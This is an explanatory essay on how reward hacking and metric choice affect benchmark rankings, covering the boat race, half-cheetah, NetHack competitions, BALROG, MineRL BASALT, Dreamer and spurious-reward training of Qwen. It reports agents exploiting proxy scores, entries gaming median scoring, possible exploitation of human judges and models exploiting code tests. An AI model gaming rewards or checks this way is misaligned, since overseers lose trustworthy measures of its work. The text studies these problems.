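### How hacking changes a ranking

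These results make it hard to interpret a first-place ranking on a proxy score. Suppose that in the invented boat race, one method learns to race and scores 200 points, while another learns to circle and scores 500. A benchmark that reports points will rank the circling method first, but a researcher who wants a racing boat should choose the other one. The circling method ranks higher because it is better at scoring points, which is the task it was actually set.

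The racing method may also have behaved well only because it had not found the lagoon yet. The small traffic networks merged politely, although their training had not taught them to value the driver on the side road. A larger network or a longer run can remove the apparent difference between two methods, so a finding that one of them does not hack is weak evidence without a record of how extensively it searched. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on Gym's half-cheetah, a robot that researchers had already studied widely. The agent discovered a cartwheel that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. Before then, researchers could easily have taken the half-cheetah's reward to be a sound measure of running.

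Ranking the hacking method first is reasonable if a benchmark exists to find out which method is better at maximising whatever reward it gets. The circling boat is then a success, and the fault lies with whoever chose the points. But this ranking needs evidence that the winning method would also search better elsewhere, which is the core requirement that Voelcker and colleagues set for any benchmark. Finding one bug by luck is poor evidence of that, and the evolution strategy reached a comparable Q*bert score in only one of its three runs.

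Automatic checks do not yet reliably show whether a high score reflects the intended goal. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy and flag large differences. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, one detector scored 89% on a traffic task and 45% on the Covid-19 task. Each of the detectors they reported fell below 60% on at least one task. Researchers can learn more by measuring something the agents did not train on, after several different amounts of training, and by watching what the agents do, which is enough to reveal a failure such as a boat that is on fire and going the wrong way.

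### NetHack and the 2021 challenge

The same problem appeared in a NetHack competition, where the people who wrote the programs did some of the exploiting. NetHack is a dungeon game played in a text terminal. To win, the player descends through about 50 levels, fetches the Amulet of Yendor and returns to the surface, which players call ascending. Each game has a new dungeon and many random events, so a stored list of moves is useless. Death is permanent, and a won game can take hundreds of thousands of steps. In 2020, researchers released a wrapper for the game, the NetHack Learning Environment. Wins are far too rare to train on, so agents usually train on changes in the game's score.

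*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a contest open to both trained agents and hand-written programs. The organisers ranked entries by number of games won, then median score, then mean score. No entry came close to winning a game, so the median score decided the order.

Hand-written bots took the top three places in the NetHack competition. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry, and its best single game scored about five times as high as that entry's best. The neural entry was itself a hybrid that used a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for most of the rest. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports a more than fourfold gap in median score, perhaps because it compares the bots with a purely neural entry. Piterbarg and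 colleagues also trained neural agents on demonstrations from AutoAscend, and these agents had more than double the median score of earlier neural agents trained on recordings alone. They found that larger networks and datasets would not be enough to match AutoAscend.

NetHack's score is only loosely connected to progress, which makes it hackable by the 2022 definition. Players earn points for actions such as killing monsters and collecting gold, as well as for going deeper into the dungeon. Hambro and colleagues calculate that a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, although the average winning game scores 6.98 million, and some experts try to win with as low a score as possible. AutoAscend scored more than 30,000 in one in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie, a strong fighter, without coming close to winning.

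Many teams took advantage of the contest's use of the median score. The type of character changed from game to game, and the median depends little on how well the strongest ones do. Teams therefore had good reason to concentrate on getting weak characters, such as tourists and healers, up to a respectable score. One way was to keep them on the first level of the dungeon, away from dangerous monsters, where they could collect points until they starved. Some entries also ended games early once the score was high enough, to save time for the rest of the evaluation. The entry that won first prize in the neural track showed signs of both tactics and did little of the dungeon exploration it was supposed to do.

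The main result still holds. The bots' lead is unlikely to come from hiding on the first level, since that tactic was most visible among the neural entries. Ranking entries by depth might have widened the lead. The order within the neural track is less certain. Hambro and colleagues concluded that future contests should use a measure that better reflects progress, perhaps by tracking achievements during the game.

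### Measuring progress in BALROG

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, introduced such a measure for language-model agents, which play from a written description of the game. BALROG is a set of six games, with NetHack the hardest. From a large collection of human NetHack games, its designers estimated how likely a player is to win after reaching each level of the dungeon, and did the same for experience level, which rises as a character kills monsters. An agent's progress in a game is the larger of the two figures:

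$$\text{progress} = \max\bigl(P(\text{win} \mid \text{dungeon level}),\ P(\text{win} \mid \text{experience level})\bigr)$$

Scores run from 0% at the starting point to 100% for winning. In the first tests, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged about 1.6%, and many models scored zero.

An agent that gathers gold on the first level earns nothing on this scale. But the measure is a proxy, and it relies on agents playing somewhat like people. A person who reaches the tenth level has usually collected armour and allies on the way, which is why reaching it predicts a win. An agent that runs straight down the stairs to the tenth level and dies there gets the same credit. An agent could also raise its experience level by killing weak monsters near the entrance.

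Results from September 2026 suggest that the last possibility matters. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models with PPO, using the change in NetHack's score as the reward. One set of agents chose single commands, such as a step north, and another chose among 78 ready-made skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. The table gives average results for Qwen-3.5-4B, one of the two models.

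| Agent | Score | BALROG progress | Deepest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single commands, before training | 36 | 0.29% | 1.17 |
| Single commands, after training | 335 | 1.94% | 1.54 |
| Skills, before training | 216 | 1.49% | 2.45 |
| Skills, after training | 675 | 4.36% | 5.51 |

Training multiplied the single-command agent's score by nine but took the agent only about a third of a level deeper. The skills agent went three levels deeper after training, though its score only tripled. The same reward therefore led to very different behaviour depending on the actions available. The order of the two middle agents also depends on the measure, with the trained single-command agent ahead on score and BALROG progress and the untrained skills agent ahead on depth. The single-command agent's progress figure probably comes from experience levels gained near the top of the dungeon.

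Neither agent was necessarily hacking. A character needs experience to survive further down, so an agent that stays near the surface to gain it may be playing sensibly. Across the whole table, score and progress rise together. Cupiał and colleagues still report all three measures because a higher score does not always correspond to winning. In their tests of 14 untrained models, skills beat single commands on all three measures, by a factor of 3.8 in score, 2.9 in progress and 2.4 in depth.

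It has since become possible to measure agents more directly, by whether they win the game. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack as a dwarven Valkyrie after 37,140 turns. Kenny believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). The model wrote its own software to play the game and won on its third attempt. In November, *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) described how the software-testing company Antithesis had also won.

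Counting wins avoids the score's loopholes. The 2021 challenge ranked entries by wins first, but every entry had zero. Astra won once in three attempts, with one of the easiest characters, which is too little evidence to rank it against another agent that can also win. The challenge's final round tested each submission on 4,096 games, with every type of character. For agents that never win, researchers still have to choose between points, depth and experience, and the ranking can depend on which they choose.

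## Minecraft tasks judged by people

Researchers who distrust NetHack's score can count an agent's wins instead, but many other tasks can't be won or lost. In 2021, the BASALT competition (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) set four such tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and build whatever they like. The organisers supplied no reward function. Instead, people watched videos of the agents and decided which had done better.

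### Why existing benchmarks test human feedback badly

Shah and colleagues designed BASALT for methods that learn from human feedback, such as demonstrations or choices between pairs of video clips. Researchers usually test these methods by taking an existing benchmark, hiding its reward during training, and then measuring how much of that reward the agent earns. Shah and colleagues argue that this is a poor test:

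1. A method that learns from feedback has to find out what people want, so a good test is one that an agent cannot pass without finding out.
2. Designers built the usual benchmarks to be hard for methods that already have the reward. Few goals are plausible in them, and the rules often reveal the right one. In many Atari games, an agent that does anything except play as intended gets stuck or dies. Constant rewards on Hopper and pure curiosity on Atari therefore scored well with no feedback at all.
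3. People pursue many different goals in Minecraft, and the game does not single one out. Information about the goal has to come from people.

One yes-or-no answer is enough to choose between two plausible goals, but choosing among 1,000 equally plausible goals takes about ten. A method that uses feedback poorly could pass a test with two plausible goals by luck, but it would almost certainly fail one with 1,000.

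Shah, the lead organiser, notes in the Alignment Newsletter that researchers who test a feedback method on Hopper can try many settings and keep those that earn the most true reward. Someone using the method on a real problem would have no true reward to consult, so published results may be too optimistic. Li and colleagues' offline experiments had this weakness. BASALT has no true reward, which makes such tuning much harder.

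In many imitation benchmarks, the demonstrations come from an agent trained on the true reward. Shah summarises a large experiment by Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues in which the best training objective for imitation differed between these demonstrations and human ones. Artificial demonstrations would be hard to produce for BASALT because its tasks are hard to automate.

The second step of the argument is well supported, but the third is less secure because the organisers chose what the agent carries. The agent starts the animal task with fencing and animal food, and the waterfall task with buckets of water, so it can narrow down the goal simply by using what it holds. In the 2022 competition, an agent that acted at random came last by a wide margin, which shows that random actions are not enough to do well. A curiosity-driven agent would be a stronger control, since curiosity beat random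 play on most Atari games.

### Four tasks and a ranking

| Task | What the agent had to do | Time limit in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Explore a plain, enter a natural cave and end the episode there | 3 minutes |
| Make a waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| Pen animals | Fence in at least two animals of the same kind beside a village house, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
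| Build a house | Add a house in the style of the village, without harming the village, and show it off | 12 minutes |

Minecraft has no camera, so the agent signalled that it was taking a picture by throwing a snowball in 2021 and by pressing the Escape key in 2022. Minecraft was not built for research, which gives it some of the independence from researchers that Bellemare and colleagues valued in Atari games, but researchers wrote the tasks.

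Teams could use any approach, including a reward function of their own, but they could not read extra data from the game's software, even during training. For example, a team could not base a reward on the game's own record of whether the agent was in a village. Shah and colleagues set this rule because a machine in the real world has no such record to read.

To score the entries, the organisers showed a judge two videos of different agents attempting the same task from the same starting point. The judge said which agent had done better, or called it a draw. A rating system called TrueSkill turned thousands of these verdicts into scores. It describes each agent's skill by a mean and a standard deviation. A win raises the mean, a loss lowers it, and the standard deviation shrinks as evidence builds up. The organisers then rescaled each agent's mean skill $x$ on a task:

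$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $x$ across the entries for that task. An agent's final score is its average $\hat{x}$ over the four tasks. The divisor has a floor of 1 so that small leads are not inflated on tasks where all the agents perform alike. If $\sigma$ were 0.1, a lead of 0.2 would count as 2 without the floor but only 0.2 with it.

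### The 2021 results

About 300 people registered, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the scores. The baseline is behavioural cloning, which the organisers supplied as a starting point.

| Task | KAIROS | Obsidian | NotYourRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
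| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animals | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| All four, averaged | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

Each of the top three teams led on a different task, which the organisers took as a sign that the tasks have different requirements. No team made much progress on the house-building task.

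The order of the top three is uncertain. TrueSkill's standard deviation for one entry on one task was typically about 0.7, so the uncertainty in an average over four tasks is roughly 0.35, much larger than the 0.12 gap between first and third. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a second round of judging could have produced a different order.

The ranking also depends on the floor in the formula, which was not in the original proposal. If the published scores on each task are divided by their own standard deviation instead, Obsidian comes first with about 1.3, followed by NotYourRL with 0.9, a team called mina with 0.7, and KAIROS with 0.5. The floor is sensible because the best and worst entries on the house task were only 0.3 apart, and dividing by such a small spread would have magnified noise. But KAIROS won because of this rule and its score on one task, since its average over the other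 three was slightly below zero.

### How the leading agents worked

KAIROS's agent combined two learned parts with a large amount of hand-written code. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, describe how it worked:

- An image classifier, trained on about 82,000 frames that people had labelled, recognised things such as caves, animals and flat ground.
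- A network trained on the demonstrations steered the agent around the landscape.
- A hand-written controller used the classifier's output to decide what to do next, and scripts carried out the building. In the cave task, a script threw the snowball once the classifier was confident that the agent was inside a cave.

The agent also kept a map, though under the rules it received no coordinates. A Minecraft character walks at 4.317 metres per second and a frame lasts 0.05 seconds, so each frame of walking moved the agent about 0.216 metres on the map. If an obstacle blocked the agent, the map became inaccurate because it still counted those frames as movement.

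Obsidian relied on imitation alone. Its method, IQ-Learn, uses demonstrations to learn a value for each action, and these values imply both a policy and a reward function. The team gave the network a memory, which helped the agent stay near a finished waterfall and end the episode there instead of wandering off.

NotYourRL came closest to what the organisers had in mind. It trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of two clips a person would prefer. The team ran short of time and generated the preferences by rule, ranking human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out of the final entry.

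A network could reach this high accuracy by recognising how people move, without learning what a waterfall is. Shah and colleagues suspect something similar, and think real human judgements would probably have helped. The result is weak evidence against reward models, because no person had chosen between the clips.

### Scripts and learning compared

Goecks and colleagues also measured how much each part of the winning agent contributed. Seven people made 268 comparisons between four kinds of player. The "engineered" agent was the winning hybrid with its learned steering replaced by random movement, but it kept the learned image classifier. The table gives TrueSkill ratings for how well each player completed the task.

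| Task | Behavioural cloning | Engineered | Hybrid | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| Waterfall | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| Animals | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| House | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| All tasks | 20.3 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 32.6 |

Most of these ratings have a standard deviation between 1.2 and 2. Overall, the engineered agent beat pure imitation by about 4 points, while learned steering added only 1.3, a difference too small to be sure of. On the cave task, where there was nothing to build, pure imitation did about as well as the engineered agent.

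Judges also rated the cloning agent the least human-like of the four, although it was the only agent that had learned everything from people. Goecks and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to get stuck in water and behind obstacles. The other two agents had a script for escaping from water.

Shah and colleagues hoped that using four different tasks would encourage general methods over hard-coding, but a partly hard-coded agent, KAIROS, won in 2021. They could justify allowing any method on the grounds that real projects do, and that any working solution counts as progress. That is reasonable if the aim is to complete the tasks, but if the aim is to compare methods, it brings back the problem that Voelcker and colleagues raised. KAIROS's controller and scripts would need rewriting for a fifth task, so its win is weak evidence of how the approach would do elsewhere. Obsidian, which came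 second, used nearly the same method on all four tasks, changing mainly the available actions and a few settings, so its result is better evidence about a learning method than KAIROS's win.

### The 2022 competition

In 2022 the organisers set the same tasks but gave teams a much stronger starting point. VPT (Video PreTraining) is a large network from OpenAI that had learned to play Minecraft from online videos of people playing. The new baseline trained VPT further on demonstrations of each task. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these average scores:

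| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two expert humans | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first) | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | 0.06 |
| Baseline | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

A combination of scripts and learned parts won again. GoUp noticed that in every task the agent walks around, finds a target and does something to it. The team used VPT for walking, trained image detectors on hand-labelled pictures to find the target, and wrote scripts for the rest, including routines for pillars, walls and doors. GoUp led on every task except the cave. UniTeam led there with an agent that searched the demonstrations for the moment most like its own situation and copied what the person did next. It searched again when the two situations diverged, or after 128 steps.

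KAIROS, which still included several of its 2021 members, tried a very different approach. People compared videos of the agent during training. A reward model learned from their choices, and the policy learned from both the reward model and the demonstrations. This approach followed the competition's aim closely. It scored about the same as the baseline, but one of the advisers gave it a research prize.

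The training limits may have held back methods that learn from preferences, so the results do not show that such methods fail in Minecraft. The organisers retrained each finalist with at most four days of computing on one ageing graphics card and ten hours of human feedback, to cover all four tasks. That budget suits a team that has already written its knowledge into scripts, but a method that must learn the same things from feedback might need far more. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that entrants in competitions of this kind can usually find some way to place highly without following the intent. They offered research prizes for that reason, and suggest providing more varied baselines in future.

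### What human judgement costs

A program can compute Hopper's return for almost nothing. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues expected human judging to cost about $100 per entry. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which describes a dataset built from the competition, reports that for 2022 the organisers spent $14,849 on 3,049 usable comparisons of 17 players, or nearly $5 per comparison and about $870 per player.

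Human judging is too expensive for teams to request after every change. In 2021, competitors judged one another's agents to produce a provisional leaderboard, but its order was completely different from the final one. In 2022, according to AIcrowd's *MineRL BASALT Competition*, the organisers instead graded one recording of each entry from 1 to 5 and did not count those grades towards the result.

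The lack of quick feedback probably kept people away. A sister competition with a fixed reward, MineRL Diamond, attracted about 450 people and 1,190 submissions, compared with 300 and 271 for BASALT. Only about five BASALT teams did something other than modify the baseline. Shah and colleagues list several likely causes, including a difficult submission system and the problem of telling, without a reward, whether a change has helped. That problem is hard to avoid, because leaving out the reward is also what prevents teams from tuning on it. BASALT submissions rose to 504 in 2022, partly because of an introductory track that had a reward function.

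Repeating the judging gives similar scores at best, because judges disagree. They also often see no difference between the agents they compare. In 2021, 80% of verdicts were draws, and in 2022 the rate fell to between 28% and 44%, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with online workers who had to pass a Minecraft quiz and justify each choice, so the two rates are hard to compare. Scores from different years cannot be compared, because each score depends on the other agents in the pool. For example, GoUp's score of 0.73 in 2022 does not show that it was better than KAIROS, which scored 0.67 in 2021.

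Human approval is a proxy for doing the task well. Shah and colleagues expected that judges might overlook things that matter, but accepted this because the teams' job in the competition was to please the judges. An agent could in principle exploit such oversights by building only the walls that appear in the video. More specific questions help to some extent. In 2022, judges also answered questions about details, and found that GoUp made waterfalls nearly as often as the expert humans but chose worse places for them and took worse pictures. However, an agent that does very little can score well on the question of which player did the least harm, as the random agent did.

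### BEDD

BEDD lets researchers reuse the human judgements. It contains the 3,049 comparisons, the videos that people compared, and software for collecting more comparisons. A researcher can run a new agent on the same test worlds and pay people to compare its videos with the stored ones, without repeating the comparisons among older agents. This puts new and old agents on one scale, though the new judgements come from different people than the original ones.

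The dataset also has 361 hours of video of people doing the tasks, in 13,928 recordings. Milani and colleagues report a success rate of 95%, but they count an attempt as a success if the player ended it, rather than dying or running out of time. This is the simplest available measure of success, but in the cave-finding task it does not require the player to have found a cave. One recording counts as a success although the player quit after less than two seconds, probably by accident, while 67 others in which the player found a cave and kept exploring may not count. Milani and colleagues say such anomalies make up less than 1% of the data.

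The rules that come with BEDD address a problem with earlier Minecraft research. Agents may use only the image on the screen. Researchers may not modify the environment, but they may simplify the set of actions if they do so for every method they compare.

### A game that everyone has filmed

Minecraft's popularity makes it easy to hire expert players, and there is a vast amount of footage of the game online. Shah counts both as advantages. Before VPT appeared, the newsletter suggested that someone could train a large model on YouTube videos and then direct it towards a BASALT task.

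The footage also changes what the benchmark tests. In 2021, much of the challenge was getting around. In 2022, every entry could do that because VPT already could, and agents differed mainly in whether they placed blocks and acted coherently. A model that has seen thousands of people build houses needs much less feedback to build one. This makes it harder to test the step in Shah and colleagues' argument that says the goal has to come from people in an open world, because people may have supplied most of the information before the experiment began.

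Whether the abundance of Minecraft footage is a fault in the benchmark depends on the intended use. Cooking and driving also appear in countless videos, so a method that combines footage with a little feedback may be what a real project needs. But a good result would not carry over to a task that nobody has filmed, such as operating a newly designed machine. A purpose-built game would be a better test of unfilmed tasks, since a model could not have seen it before. Researchers can also give every method the same pretrained model, as the 2022 organisers did, so that differences between entries don't come from the pretrained model.

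### The diamond task

Minecraft also has a standard task with a fixed reward, obtaining a diamond. The player has to gather wood for a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, and use that to mine iron for an iron pickaxe before digging for diamonds deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second. The player usually receives a reward at each of 12 milestones, the last of which is the diamond.

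Scores for obtaining a diamond in Minecraft can be hard to compare, even though no human judge is needed. Many of the methods said to have solved the task read the full state of the game, used a heavily simplified set of actions, or changed how the game works. BEDD's rules exist partly for this reason.

The best-known result shows how many such choices there can be. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, present Dreamer, a model-based method that trains its policy on its own predictions of the game. *Nature* published the work in 2025. Dreamer was the first method to find diamonds without human recordings or a hand-designed sequence of easier tasks. It played through MineRL, a Minecraft wrapper that already replaced the game's crafting menus with abstract actions, so an agent could make a pickaxe without dragging items around with a mouse.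 Hafner and colleagues made further changes:

- MineRL ended the episode when the agent broke a block of diamond ore. The diamond sometimes falls to the ground, so many successful attempts ended before the agent could pick it up and collect the reward. They removed this rule.
- A jump requires holding the key for more than one step. They had the software hold it for 200 milliseconds.
- They turned the possible actions into a single list, from which the agent picks one at each step.
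- Every milestone earned 1 point, where the original reward had given more for more valuable items.
- For breaking blocks, they adopted a setting from an earlier project, because a policy that chooses partly at random struggles to keep a key pressed.

The first change corrects an obvious fault, but the last one matters more for comparing methods. Suppose that breaking a block takes 60 steps in a row and the policy presses the key with a probability of 0.9 at each step. Its chance of success on a given attempt is $0.9^{60}$, or about 1 in 550. If the block took only 5 steps, the chance would be 59%. A policy without randomness would not have this problem. The setting therefore removes an obstacle for methods that explore by acting at random, including Dreamer and PPO.

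These changes do not undermine Dreamer's lead over the three methods that Hafner and colleagues tested with it on this task. After 100 million steps, Dreamer averaged 9.1 points per episode, against 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO, and only Dreamer found diamonds. The comparison with VPT is less direct because VPT had to work the crafting menus with a mouse. Hafner and colleagues note that VPT needed 720 GPUs for nine days to learn to get diamonds, while Dreamer needed one GPU for the same time, but this difference reflects the interface as well as the method.

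The choice of score also affects how successful a method appears. All ten of Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer training runs found at least one diamond, but by the end of training Dreamer obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. The method reliably discovers how to get a diamond, but the resulting policy rarely does it.

A later version, Dreamer 4, went back to the game's own controls. Its version of the task follows VPT's (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025).

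| | Dreamer | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | 100 million steps of its own play | 2,500 hours of recorded human play, with no practice in the game |
| Observes | A small image, plus item counts, health, hunger and breath | The screen image |
| Crafts | With abstract actions | With mouse and keyboard, in the game's menus |
| Help with the order of steps | A reward at each of 12 milestones | A fixed sequence of prompts during the test |
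| Episode length | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |

Dreamer 4's task has harder controls, but its prompts make it easier by leading the agent from one step to the next. It also allows twice as much time. The diamond rates in the two columns therefore cannot be compared, even though both tasks end with a diamond in Minecraft.

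## Language models trained on mathematics with random rewards

VPT learned about Minecraft from online videos before it was given a task. Language models are likewise trained on a great deal of mathematics before reinforcement learning begins, possibly including the questions later used to test them. In 2025, researchers found that one widely used model could improve greatly on a standard mathematics test even when its rewards during reinforcement learning were random.

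### Training with an answer checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model is the policy. Each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word, and an episode is one complete solution. The program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming questions, it runs tests instead, and a model can sometimes exploit them.

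A popular method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). According to *OR Else* (2026), it first appeared in DeepSeekMath, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 later used it on a larger scale. PPO needs a second network to judge whether an answer was better than expected. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and compares them with one another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, define the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ as

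$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $\bar r$ is the group's average. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With four answers, the advantages are:

| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
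| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, $s$ is zero, so the code adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. Dividing by $s$ is a design choice, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it gives extra weight to questions the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

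The advantages in a group always add up to zero. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and coin flips give them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Training then makes two of them more likely and the other two less likely. A model that is usually right therefore gains nothing, on average, from having its correct answers rewarded by chance.

### Five rewards for one model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised for mathematics. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table shows its gains after 300 training steps.

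| Reward | What earns 1 point | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong | An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues kept the training questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for repeating that answer. These wrong answers were plausible, and the researchers suggest that many were close to correct, so the reward still favours mostly sound reasoning. The model also earns the reward only if the checker can find an answer in its response, so the reward is partly for formatting.

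Wrong labels do not always help. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training entirely on wrong labels lowered accuracy, even though the model's average reward was 149% higher than on clean data. The labels were mistakes the model already tended to make, so it could easily earn reward by repeating them.

The results also varied across the ten models that Shao and colleagues tested. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, made significant gains only with correct rewards. Meta's Llama models improved little or got worse with random and wrong rewards. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B could easily conclude that the reward works, because nearly any reward improves that model.

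### Reasoning in code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It had no way to run the code, so it wrote the expected output itself, often accurately. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually rose to 95.6%.

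Shao and colleagues proposed that training had amplified the model's useful habit of solving problems with code. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the model's gain came from questions where it switched from words to code. They then tested the idea by making models begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any additional training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. The Llama model never wrote code unprompted, so it had no such habit to amplify.

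Code explains only part of the effect. When Shao and colleagues rewarded responses for containing a boxed answer only if they included no Python, the format reward stopped helping. But rewarding wrong answers with the same restriction still raised the MATH-500 score as much as it had without the restriction. Other habits, such as not repeating the same text, may have contributed.

### The clipping rule

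A useful habit does not explain how random rewards could favour it, since their advantages average zero. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that GRPO takes from PPO to limit how far each update moves the policy. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. GRPO maximises

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

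where clip holds $\rho$ between the two limits, and $\varepsilon$ is usually about 0.2. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, a positive advantage can't push it any higher, but a negative one can still push it down. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only a positive advantage has any effect. Between the limits, random pushes cancel out on average.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, show how the clipping rule favours likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so the rule can only raise its probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either. Random rewards would therefore strengthen whatever the model already writes with high confidence.

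Two studies support this explanation. Shao and colleagues avoided clipping in three ways and found no reliable improvement over 650 steps. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that under random rewards, scores stayed flat with simpler methods such as RLOO, while PPO and GRPO could raise or lower them considerably. They also found that GRPO favoured choices that were already likely at the start in a simple choice problem without a language model.

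Chen and colleagues got the opposite result. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scores often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the main part of the update is about 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is limited evidence that clipping is unimportant, because the main part averages out under random rewards, while even a small bias can build up over many updates. The runs are better evidence, but both groups found training without clipping erratic. Shao and colleagues report that an unclipped run can reach a high score by chance, so a handful of runs could support either conclusion.

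Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do them less damage. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, the correct answers lose on average

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

of the total advantage they should receive, before division by $s$. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is also 1.75 when only two are correct, and in every case it equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have provided. Chen and colleagues add that wrongly rewarded answers account for less of the damage in stronger models. This may explain why those models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

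Their experiments do show that the effect extends beyond Qwen. A Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training broke down at around step 150. The model also improved with clipping.

### Test questions in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data had included the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each question and prompted them to continue. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of the question word for word, and how often it gave the right answer from the partial question.

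| Test | Model | Rest of question reproduced | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | Llama3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Because LiveMathBench is a newer test, the drop to zero on it is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's pretraining data, a problem known as contamination. The same model reproduced 20% of the questions in AIME 2024, an American school competition, and none of those in AIME 2025.

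To test random rewards without contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. Each problem takes 1 to 20 steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with the same number of steps and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on problems of 5 and 10 steps. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer problems, and rewarding incorrect answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's skill at mathematics, explains the gains on MATH-500.

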